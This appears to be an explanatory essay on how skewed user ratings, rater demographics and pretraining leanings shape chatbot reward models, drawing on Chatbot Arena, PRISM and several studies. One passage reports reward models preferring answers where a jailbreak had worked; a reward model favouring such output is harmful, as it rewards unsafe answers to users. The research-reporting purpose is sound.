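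Arena's organisers published an analysis of this kind in August 2024, which also covered headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. After they adjusted for style, GPT-4o mini dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The adjustment isn't perfect, because a longer answer is sometimes better, for example when it explains a step that a shorter one skips. Some of the apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for thoroughness.

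Voters' standards have also risen. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only votes between models that had not changed during that time, so any trend had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% over the period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

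The increase was about the same when the researchers followed individual voters, so it did not come only from harsher people joining. New voters were also stricter from their first vote than those who had joined earlier. The researchers found that harder prompts, changes to the website and differences in answer length did not explain the trend. But they identified voters by IP address, so some voters counted as individuals may have been several people on one connection.

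Comparisons between models were much more stable. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model just as often as before. But a thumbs-down is an absolute judgement, like a "both are bad" vote. If ChatGPT's users became pickier in the same way, a thumbs-down from 2024 may mean only that an answer fell short of newer models, while an equally good answer from 2023 got a thumbs-up. A reward model trained on both years would then learn from contradictory labels.

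Chen and colleagues suggest a fairly cheap correction. A company can keep a few old models unchanged, have people judge them every month, and subtract the trend in those judgements from all the other judgements. In their data, this reduced the average monthly rise from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2.

### Which companies get Arena's data

Arena's visitors are volunteers, but much of the benefit goes to large companies. When a company serves its model through its own API, it receives the prompts that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues examined about two million votes and 243 models, and estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data, Google 19.2%, and those two companies plus Meta and Anthropic 62.8%. They estimated that another 83 models with openly available parameters had together received 29.7%. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request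 only 20% of the data involving their models.

The imbalance arose because the site showed some companies' models far more often than others, retired open models more readily, and let a few companies test unreleased versions in private. Meta tested 27 such versions shortly before it released Llama 4. A company could then publish the score of its best version and withhold the rest. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking, so they had an interest in the outcome, which they disclose.

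A company that picks the highest-scoring of many versions selects for luck as well as quality. When Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. But a company can also learn what voters like from private testing. If it releases the version that did best, Arena's visitors have influenced the model even if none of their votes or prompts entered its training data.

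To test the value of the data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B, so a win rate of 50% means the two were equally good. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Singh and colleagues conclude that training on Arena data helps a model do well on Arena but does little for its general ability.

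The first half of that conclusion is well supported. About 7% of Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. The second half is less certain, because a multiple-choice test can't measure whether a model has become better at helping people. A stronger test would use requests from people who had never visited Arena, such as the donated ChatGPT conversations from India or Brazil.

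### Models trained on volunteers' data

Volunteers can influence a model simply by choosing which conversations to share. ShareGPT was a browser extension for publishing ChatGPT conversations. Users had to click to share each one, so they probably chose those they found impressive or funny. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that the extension collected over 400,000 conversations, of which 90,000 became a public dataset. LMSYS used this dataset to train Vicuna, then made Vicuna the default model on its website. As a result, about half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with a model trained on conversations that earlier ChatGPT users had chosen to share.

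Zhao and colleagues trained WildLlama, a small Llama 2 model, on the WildChat logs. Visitors influenced the model mainly through what they asked, because the answers it learned from came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildLlama scored 6.35 out of 10 on MT-Bench, slightly above Vicuna (6.13) and Meta's chat version of Llama 2 (6.26), and did particularly well at role-play and coding.

Developers can also use votes to choose which answers to train on. Zheng and colleagues trained one Llama 2 model on 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for, and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The first scored 5.86 on MT-Bench and the second 6.03, up from 3.95 before this training. The researchers attribute the gap between the two to the open models' weaker answers, which selection by vote did not make up for, though the first model also had less data.

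OpenAssistant is the clearest documented case of volunteers' tastes entering a model, because its rankings trained a reward model that was then used to train a 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Kilcher and colleagues published scores for this version and for a similar one trained only to imitate the volunteers' conversations. The version trained with the reward model scored higher in a ranking judged by language models (1,068 points against 979) but lower on a set of programming problems (15% against 20%).

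Another of the project's models, based on the open model Falcon, was fine-tuned only on the conversations that volunteers had ranked highest. This training did much more to make its answers sound good than to help it write working code. The model scored 1,192 in the same ranking, ahead of ChatGPT's 1,110, but scored only 9% on the programming problems, compared with ChatGPT's 72%. The judges in the ranking were language models, and people might have rated its answers lower.

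## Can millions of ratings still give the wrong answer?

Yes, because more ratings reduce only random error. If people with one opinion are more likely to rate than people with another, the average stays wrong however many ratings the company collects.

### When dissatisfied users rate more often

Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 80% of them satisfy the user. Satisfied users rate an answer 0.5% of the time, and dissatisfied users 2.5% of the time (these numbers are invented). The 80,000 satisfactory answers then get 400 thumbs-ups, and the other 20,000 get 500 thumbs-downs. Only 44% of the ratings are positive, even though 80% of the answers satisfied the user.

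With a hundred times as many answers, the company would get 40,000 thumbs-ups and 50,000 thumbs-downs, so 44% would still be positive. The usual margin of error would shrink from about 3 percentage points to 0.3, making the company more confident in the wrong figure.

Statisticians call such ratings "missing not at random" because whether a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. Suppose instead that users rated answers about code more often than answers about cooking, but satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate within each topic. The company could then correct the average by weighting each topic by its share of all answers. It can't do the same for satisfaction, because it doesn't know how satisfied the silent users were.

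The ratings don't reveal the problem either. The company would see the same 400 thumbs-ups and 500 thumbs-downs if only 44% of answers were satisfactory and users rated 0.9% of answers whether or not they were satisfied. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) suggests sensitivity analysis for preference data with this kind of gap, which means checking how the result changes under different assumptions. Here, if dissatisfied users are one to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the true satisfaction rate could be anywhere from 44% to 89%.

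Ratings are about this rare in at least one real product. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. They rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%) with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model classified the tone of about 7% of the developers' messages as negative and 1% as positive. Complaints far outnumbered praise, as they do in the public chat logs, but that doesn't mean most of the developers were unhappy.

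*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulates how large the error can get. Simulated users rated some of a set of answers that GPT-4 had already scored, about 62% of them as good. When satisfaction had no effect on who rated, the share of positive ratings was off by 2.5 percentage points. The error rose to 18 points when dissatisfied users were up to three times as likely to rate, and to 43 points when they were up to thirty times as likely. Morandi and Viswanathan, who work at Cisco, also mention a real chatbot with 34% positive ratings and a "recovered true quality" of 83%. The example comes from their own earlier disclosure, and "recovered" suggests that the 83% is also an estimate.

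Dissatisfied people don't always rate more, though. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service. About 94% said they very often rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. When the researchers asked them to rate ten songs picked at random, high ratings were many times rarer than among the songs they had chosen to rate, partly because listeners could steer the radio towards music they liked. Chatbot users may similarly stop asking for things the chatbot does badly, so the share of thumbs-ups can also be too high.

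Implicit feedback has the same weakness. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied answer as one the user both liked and acted on. If users like 80% of answers but copy only a tenth of those, they copy 8% of all answers. A company that counted every uncopied answer as a failure would conclude that 92% had failed.

A biased percentage can still be useful for comparing two versions of a model. In the invented example, a better version that satisfied 85% of users would get 53% positive ratings, up from 44%. But the comparison can fail if the new version changes who rates. A friendlier version might satisfy only 78% of users but make the dissatisfied ones less inclined to complain, so that they are four times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, instead of five times. Its share of positive ratings would rise from 44% to 47% even though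 it satisfied fewer users.

### What seven million ratings are worth

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of a sample that nobody drew at random. Applied to ratings, it is:

average among raters − average among all users = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of users who rate, ρ (rho) is the correlation between whether users rate and what their opinions are, and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of users' opinions, a measure of how much they differ. The correlation is zero if raters have the same opinions on average as everyone else. The formula holds whatever people's reasons for rating, as long as they report their opinions truthfully.

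Meng uses it to work out how many people a company would have to draw at random to get an equally accurate answer:

equivalent random sample ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 700 million users, 1% of them rate its answers, and the correlation between whether users rate and what they think is 0.005. The formula gives 0.01/0.99 × 1/0.000025, or about 404. Ratings from those seven million people give about as accurate an estimate of average opinion as ratings from 404 users drawn at random.

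Even a correlation of 0.005 between users' opinions and whether they rate can skew the results. If users are evenly split on a question, that correlation means 1.05% of one side rate and 0.95% of the other. The raters then split 52.5% to 47.5%, an error of 2.5 percentage points, which is typical of a random poll of 404 people. But the usual margin of error for seven million responses is 0.04 points, so the company would be very sure of a figure whose error was more than sixty times that margin.

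The value of 0.005 comes from Meng's comparison of a large online survey with the result of the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's voters were slightly less likely to report their choice, which gave a correlation of about −0.005. At that level, responses from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, were about as informative as 400 random ones. The correlation for chatbot ratings could be much larger or smaller. In the example with 900 ratings, it is about −0.085, which makes all 900 roughly as informative as one answer picked at random.

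No company can calculate this correlation from its ratings alone, because the data include only users who rate. Meng had the election result to compare with. Chatbot companies have no such benchmark for tone or helpfulness unless they ask the users who don't rate.

Recruiting more raters is an inefficient way to improve accuracy. If the correlation stayed at 0.005, the company would need 140 million raters, a fifth of all its users, to match the accuracy of a random sample of 10,000 users. It could get the same accuracy from the original seven million raters by reducing the correlation to 0.001.

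Size does help when the data covers most of the population. Meng compares a data set covering 80% of a population with a survey sent to 1% of it, to which 60% respond. The larger data set is more accurate unless its correlation is more than about 26 times the survey's. This supports using implicit feedback, since a company can examine far more conversations than users rate. But the company has to infer users' opinions from what they write, and the formula doesn't account for mistakes in those inferences.

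Large surveys have gone badly wrong in this way. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021. An Axios-Ipsos poll with about 1,000 responses a week, from a panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses, overestimated it by about 4 points. In April, a week of the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

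*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects that this measure doesn't show whether a survey is good enough for other purposes, such as following trends. The objection is reasonable and applies to chatbots too, because companies often want to know whether a new version is better, rather than exactly how many people like it. But the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the increase in vaccinations as well as the level.

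The correlation also differs from question to question. Raters may judge broken code much as other users do, but like flattery more or less than other users. A reward model learns about thousands of such questions at once, so a single figure for the quality of a company's ratings wouldn't be much use.

### How skewed ratings can flip a default

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are professional writers and half are hobbyists, and both ask for comments on their drafts. The chatbot can be blunt and list the faults, or gentle and start with the strengths. In this example, whose numbers are also invented, professionals prefer the blunt answer 70% of the time and hobbyists 25%. Averaged over all users, the blunt answer wins 47.5% of comparisons, so the gentle one wins narrowly and should be the default.

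If 80% of the raters are professionals, the blunt answer wins 61% of the comparisons the company sees (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 25%) and becomes the default. The same happens whenever professionals make up more than about 56% of raters.

The reward model turns these percentages into scores. If the blunt answer wins a share p of comparisons, the formula from the Bradley-Terry model gives the gap between its score and the gentle answer's score as:

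d = ln(p / (1 − p))

The gap is about −0.10 for all users and +0.45 for the raters. The next stage of training enlarges this difference.

In RLHF, the chat model usually learns to get high scores without moving too far from how it behaved before. The limit on its movement is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

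average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, then at the best balance between score and penalty, the new model is e^(d/β) times as likely to give the blunt answer as the gentle one.

With β = 0.1, the scores from all users would make the blunt answer about 0.37 times as likely as the gentle one (e^−1.0), so the chatbot would be blunt 27% of the time. The scores from the skewed raters would make the blunt answer about 88 times as likely (e^4.47), so the chatbot would be blunt 99% of the time.

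The jump is so large because dividing by 0.1 raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. Odds of 61 to 39 are about 1.56 to 1, and 1.56 to the tenth power is close to 88. A weak penalty therefore makes the chatbot blunt almost all the time, even though only a modest majority of ratings favor bluntness. With β = 1, it would be blunt 61% of the time, matching the raters. In practice, training may stop before it reaches this balance and the reward model makes errors, so a real model could end up less extreme.

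The table shows how often each group would get the kind of answer it prefers.

| Users | Scores from all users | Scores from skewed raters |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 41% | 70% |
| Hobbyists | 62% | 26% |
| Everyone | 51% | 48% |

Average satisfaction falls by less than four percentage points, because a default flips most easily when people are almost evenly divided between the two choices. The flip mostly changes who benefits. A company that watched only the average could easily miss that hobbyists had gone from getting what they wanted most of the time to getting it about a quarter of the time.

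### How a reward model combines people who disagree

With only two possible answers, the reward model gives the higher score to the one that wins most comparisons. With three or more, it can score an answer above one that would beat it in a direct vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the reward model lacks information that affects people's judgements, such as who is judging, the usual training method ranks answers in the same order as a voting method called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data and comparisons that cover every pair of answers equally often.

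For example, the chatbot could answer the earlier spreadsheet request with a bare formula, a formula with a short note, or a full tutorial. Suppose 60% of raters are practised users, who like the bare formula best, then the note, then the tutorial. The other 40% are beginners, who like the note best, then the tutorial, then the bare formula. The bare formula beats each of the other two 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. The note beats the bare formula 40% of the time and the tutorial every time, so its Borda count is the average, 0.7. The reward model therefore gives the note the highest score, although most raters prefer the bare formula.

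Whether raters favour what many people would call a sensible compromise depends on who the raters are and which answers they compare. If practised users make up 80% of raters, the bare formula's count rises to 0.8 and the note's falls to 0.6, so the formula wins. The formula also wins at 60% if the company never shows anyone the tutorial, because the note then loses its easy wins over the tutorial.

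Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count can also reward dishonesty. If the practised users in the 60% case pretended to prefer the tutorial to the note, the note's count would drop to 0.4 and the bare formula would win. Ordinary users are unlikely to plan this, since they don't know which comparisons matter, but an organised group might.

A more serious problem is that comparisons don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college, whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 point to anyone else, because it wastes their time. If a fifth of students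 have low incomes, mentioning it is worth 1.2 points on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but answers that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons.

A perfectly representative set of raters wouldn't fix this, because the same 80% would still vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They acknowledge that ignoring how strongly people feel has the advantage of preventing a small group with extreme preferences from outweighing everybody else.

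They also used real data from Anthropic to test the effect of mixing conflicting judgements. Raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but the reward model couldn't see which standard applied. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs with one safe answer and one in which a jailbreak had worked. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements preferred the unsafe answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. A company that combines ratings from people with different standards may get a similar blend, which neither group would have chosen.

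### When a skewed group does no harm

If everyone agrees, it doesn't matter who rates. In Meng's formula, σ and the error are then both zero, so a single rater would be enough. People nearly agree on some questions, such as whether a program runs or whether a reply is in the right language. The mix of raters also doesn't matter if the groups agree on average, even when people within each group disagree. If 60% of professionals and 60% of hobbyists preferred blunt comments, any mixture of the two would give 60%.

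The default can be right even when the groups agree less closely. If 70% of professionals and 55% of hobbyists preferred the blunt answer, it would win with any mixture of the two groups. The mixture would still affect how often the chatbot was blunt. With β = 0.1 and a chatbot that starts out blunt half the time, training on hobbyists' ratings alone would make it blunt 88% of the time, compared with almost always for professionals' ratings alone.

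Skew in who rates does no harm if it is unrelated to what the company wants to learn. Suppose people who use a chatbot on a laptop rate more often than people who use it on a phone. This doesn't affect what the company learns about politeness if both groups want the same amount of it, but it could easily affect what the company learns about length, because long answers are harder to read on a small screen.

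The ranking can also be correct when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people's views of each answer vary around its average in the same way, as with ordinary random noise, the reward model ranks the answers correctly for the people who rated. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about the grant differ much more than opinions about most other advice.

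The reward model is most useful when it has the user's group as an input. With the writers, it could learn a gap of +0.85 for professionals and −1.10 for hobbyists, and the chat model could be blunt with one group and gentle with the other. Professionals would then get the answer they prefer about 70% of the time and hobbyists about 75%, far above the 51% average from scores that represented all users equally but gave everyone the same default. Having four times as many professional raters as hobbyists would only make the estimate for hobbyists less precise. With 200 hobbyist ratings, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points.

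The chat model needs the same clue as the reward model, such as a mention of an editor's deadline or a first short story. The hobbyists who rate responses must also resemble those who don't. If only the most confident hobbyists give ratings, the model will learn to treat all hobbyists as if they were confident.

A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a rating. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that preference data often comes from prompts that users wrote themselves, which makes it hard to separate the effect of what people ask about from the effect of what they want. If most of the hobbyists in the data write poetry and most of the professionals write reports, the model may learn to favor gentle feedback on poems and blunt feedback on reports. A professional poet would then get feedback meant for a hobbyist, and the ratings might include too few professional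 poets for the company to notice.

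## Do different groups of raters produce different models?

In experiments, different groups of raters do produce different models, though the differences are mostly small. Researchers recruited the raters or used answers from existing surveys, so the experiments can show that the mix of raters matters under test conditions, but not how much it has mattered in ChatGPT or any other product.

### Training one model per group

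The most direct test is to train copies of the same model on different groups' ratings and compare the results. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany, recruited through Prolific. Each person rated five chatbot answers on a five-point scale for how toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased and helpful they were. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 answers, with about three people rating each answer.

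All the questions concerned gender, and some were openly hostile to women. The answers came from an uncensored model, which the researchers sometimes told to reply as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. People probably disagree more about such answers than about a recipe or a cover letter, so group differences had a good chance of appearing in this experiment.

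The groups rated the answers differently. Men had 18% lower odds than otherwise similar women of giving a higher toxicity rating. If a woman had a 50% chance of calling an answer toxic, a similar man would have had about a 45% chance. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White ones. Germans and Americans did not differ clearly on any of the five scales.

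Of the 70 comparisons in the analysis, seven were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce three or four. The difference between Black and White participants was among the four strongest results. The evidence was weaker for the gap between men and women on toxicity, and weaker still for the political gap.

Ali and colleagues then trained seven small open models separately on each group's ratings. The models had 1 to 14 billion parameters and few or no safeguards. Each comparison used the same number of ratings from both groups. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison by ethnicity used at most 690 ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored each of the trained models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked it as emotionally aware (1) or not (0).

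| Groups compared | How their ratings differed | How the trained models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated answers less toxic | Toxicity was 0.035 lower with women's ratings |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated answers more emotionally aware | Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings |
| White and Black participants | Black participants rated answers more emotionally aware | Emotional awareness was 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings |

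A difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. In all three comparisons, the group that judged the original answers more harshly produced the better-scoring model. This may be because harsher raters point out more problems for training to correct.

But GPT-4o-mini rated the new models' answers. Two human experts checked 50 answers and agreed with it about 85% of the time, but the researchers did not ask the original groups to judge the new models. Black participants might have found the model trained on their own ratings more emotionally aware than the other one.

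The results were consistent across the seven models, but all seven were trained on feedback from the same people. A different group of 138 Black participants might have produced a larger gap or none.

The group differences had no detectable effect on the measure that the models weren't trained on. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness from models trained on men's. But training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as training on the ratings of emotional awareness (0.083), so the group differences may also have affected the other measure, but too little to detect.

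### Technical choices made a bigger difference

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and used the ratings. The table compares the effect of each choice on toxicity with the effect of using women's ratings instead of men's.

| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of two options | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
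| DPO instead of GRPO | 0.139 |
| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Meta also uses DPO (direct preference optimisation) for its AI characters. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each one's score compares with the average. DPO's large advantage may be specific to this small dataset, since companies use reinforcement learning successfully on a much larger scale.

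Some of the other differences come from the amount of training data. Raters agreed completely on only about one answer in seven, so the models trained on unanimous ratings had little data. The two-option version also had less data because it left out neutral ratings.

The amount of data doesn't fully explain the results. Averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer, but averaging reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for majority voting. If two people rate an answer 2 out of 5 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2, which ignores the third person's objection, while the average is 3. A company that recruits a varied group of raters and then keeps only the majority's view may lose much of the benefit.

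### What people ask and which models they like

Users choose the questions as well as rate the answers, so training on separate groups' ratings of the same answers leaves out part of their influence. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers both. In late 2023, the researchers paid 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, to complete a survey about themselves and then talk to chatbots. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each person was asked for two conversations about anything, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest.

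Software sorted 70% of the opening messages into 22 topics. Kirk and colleagues then estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of raising each topic within the same type of conversation. About 11% of these links were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men, and older people talked more about elections and travel. Black participants raised climate change less often than White participants. People born in the United States asked about abortion more than people from any other region.

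Still, people from different backgrounds mostly asked about similar things. The researchers examined small clusters of nearly identical messages, and 84% of the clusters were at least as diverse as a random sample would be. In one cluster, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. People who asked the same question still preferred different answers, so matching the questions would not remove the disagreement.

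Participants in the survey largely agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each quality between 86 and 89 on average on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. The mix of raters therefore probably affects how a chatbot discusses abortion or religion more than it affects factual accuracy.

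Kirk and colleagues ranked the models using a method related to Google's PageRank. It scores each model by the share of time someone would spend there if they moved at random from model to model, more often towards those that won comparisons. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall. Relative to the same overall ranking, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and the French model Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because even random samples of 100 people varied a great deal in which of the top ten models they put first.

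The topic also affected the ranking. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but poorly when people could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the opposite.

GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while Zephyr ranked higher. Arena's voters had chosen to visit the site and often asked about code, whereas PRISM's participants were paid and mostly discussed values and disputed topics. PRISM also told the models to keep their answers to 50 words or fewer, which would have reduced the advantage that long answers have in Arena. Because the topics and answer lengths differed as well as the raters, the comparison can't show how much of the difference in rankings came from the raters.

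### When a panel chooses for everyone

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small panel picks one model for a whole country. They drew the panels from US and British samples that roughly matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Some panels had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from the whole sample. Others had 100 people who were all men, all White or all aged 45 or over. Each panel chose the model with its highest average rating, and the researchers looked at how other people had rated that model.

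In the US sample, smaller panels were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. All-male panels also chose worse for the population than random panels of the same size. All-White panels appeared to choose slightly better for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't White.

The last result probably occurred because most people in the sample were White, so an all-White panel identified the majority's favourite more reliably than a mixed one did. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel and missed that everyone else was worse off, much as the average hid the hobbyists' loss in the earlier example about comments on drafts.

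When US participants compared the most popular model with three others, they rated it highest 45% of the time. That is more than the 25% expected by chance, but they still preferred another model more often than not.

This simulation is about choosing between finished models, as companies do in A/B tests. Training a model on each panel's ratings could have larger or smaller effects.

### Whose opinions models favour

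Researchers can also start with a finished model and look for the people whose opinions it resembles. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this with questions from US opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier Americans. This suggested that the raters had influenced the models, but the comparison couldn't separate their effect from that of OpenAI's instructions or the rest of the training.

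Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, asked the same question about seven open reward models, using data gathered mostly in 2024. Each reward model scored every possible answer to 493 poll questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population giving a range of answers, and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For questions whose answers have a natural order, the match on each question is:

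match = 1 − W / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of possible answers, and W measures what share of the reward model's answers would have to change, and by how many steps, to match the group's percentages. If a reward model is split 70% to 30% between two answers and a group is split evenly, W is 0.2 and the match is 0.8.

How well a reward model matched a group depended more on the model than on the group. In a similar test with PRISM's participants, the match with all participants combined ranged from 0.73 for the worst reward model to 0.93 for the best. But the groups ranked in a similar order across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the poll questions. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked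 low.

This is nearly the opposite of the 2023 finding on education and income. The results may differ because the models differ and because a reward model's scores aren't the same thing as a chatbot's answers. The measure may also favour some groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* that a model whose answers vary widely tends to match groups whose answers also vary widely, even if it doesn't favour the same answers. If less-educated people disagreed more among themselves, a reward model with no strong preference among the answers would appear to match their views.

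Elle trained no models, so the results can't show that raters caused these leanings. The seven reward models came from five different projects, including the volunteer project OpenAssistant. Their similar leanings towards certain groups may therefore come more from something they have in common, such as similar pretraining text, than from any one set of raters.

Occhipinti and colleagues had 23 open models judge how offensive, polite or intimate a text was, and compared the results with ratings from different groups of people. Eleven of the models came in two versions, one that had only been pretrained and one that had been trained further to follow instructions. The pretrained versions already matched White raters better than Black raters, by an average of 0.089 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the instruction-trained versions, the gap was 0.047. The later training seems to have reduced the gap,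 though the size of both gaps depends partly on how many people from each group rated a text.

Pretrained models generally matched the oldest raters best, while most instruction-trained models matched the youngest. Feedback from young people could cause this shift, but so could the example answers, written rules and synthetic data that are also part of instruction training.

These findings also cast some doubt on the comparison by ethnicity in Ali and colleagues' experiment. If GPT-4o-mini also judges more like White raters than like Black raters, it would tend to give higher scores to models trained on White participants' ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues did not test that model, but they cite an earlier study in which two proprietary models were furthest from Black raters.

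### Reward models begin with leanings of their own

A reward model usually starts as a language model, which already has tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether preference data removes them. They gave ten leading open reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every word in each model's vocabulary. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success". Even when one developer used the same preference data for both kinds, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

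The researchers traced this difference to the language models themselves. The earlier example about drafts turned scores into probabilities, given a KL penalty of strength β. Reversing that calculation gives the scores that would have turned one model into another:

score = β × log(probability in Llama / probability in Gemma) + a constant

Words that neither model would use can get extreme values, so the researchers gave more weight to words that at least one was likely to choose. In the resulting ranking of more than 85,000 words and word fragments, "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting symbol. Llama differed from Gemma as if somebody had trained it to prefer freedom to love. The same contrast appeared in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models the researchers tested.

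Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The gap between them narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Larger datasets reduced it further, but removing most of it took about 100,000 comparisons. Even then, both models still differed from reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model that favoured relationships even more than Gemma did. Another team had trained a Llama and a Gemma reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these still differed clearly, possibly because the team used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

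Raters change a reward model's values, but a reward model trained on a small dataset keeps many of the values of the language model it started from. The chat model also starts as a language model, so a leaning can enter it twice, through its own habits and through the scores that train it. Raters still have an influence, since Ali and colleagues found similar differences between rater groups across models from several families. But a leaning in a finished chatbot is weak evidence about who rated its answers.

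The experiment covered only two kinds of value and used mostly one-word answers. A company with millions of comparisons might remove more of the original leaning, but the results for Qwen suggest that it should check how much remains.

### Age, gender and race predict little about a person's ratings

Members of the same group disagree a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.38 among both women and men, and ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants.

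In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing a person's background helps predict their ratings. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people in the United States had given 147,297 ratings of how offensive, polite, intimate, safe or positive a text was. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict each rating. Some versions received only the text, while others also received either the rater's age, gender, race and education or an ID number for the rater.

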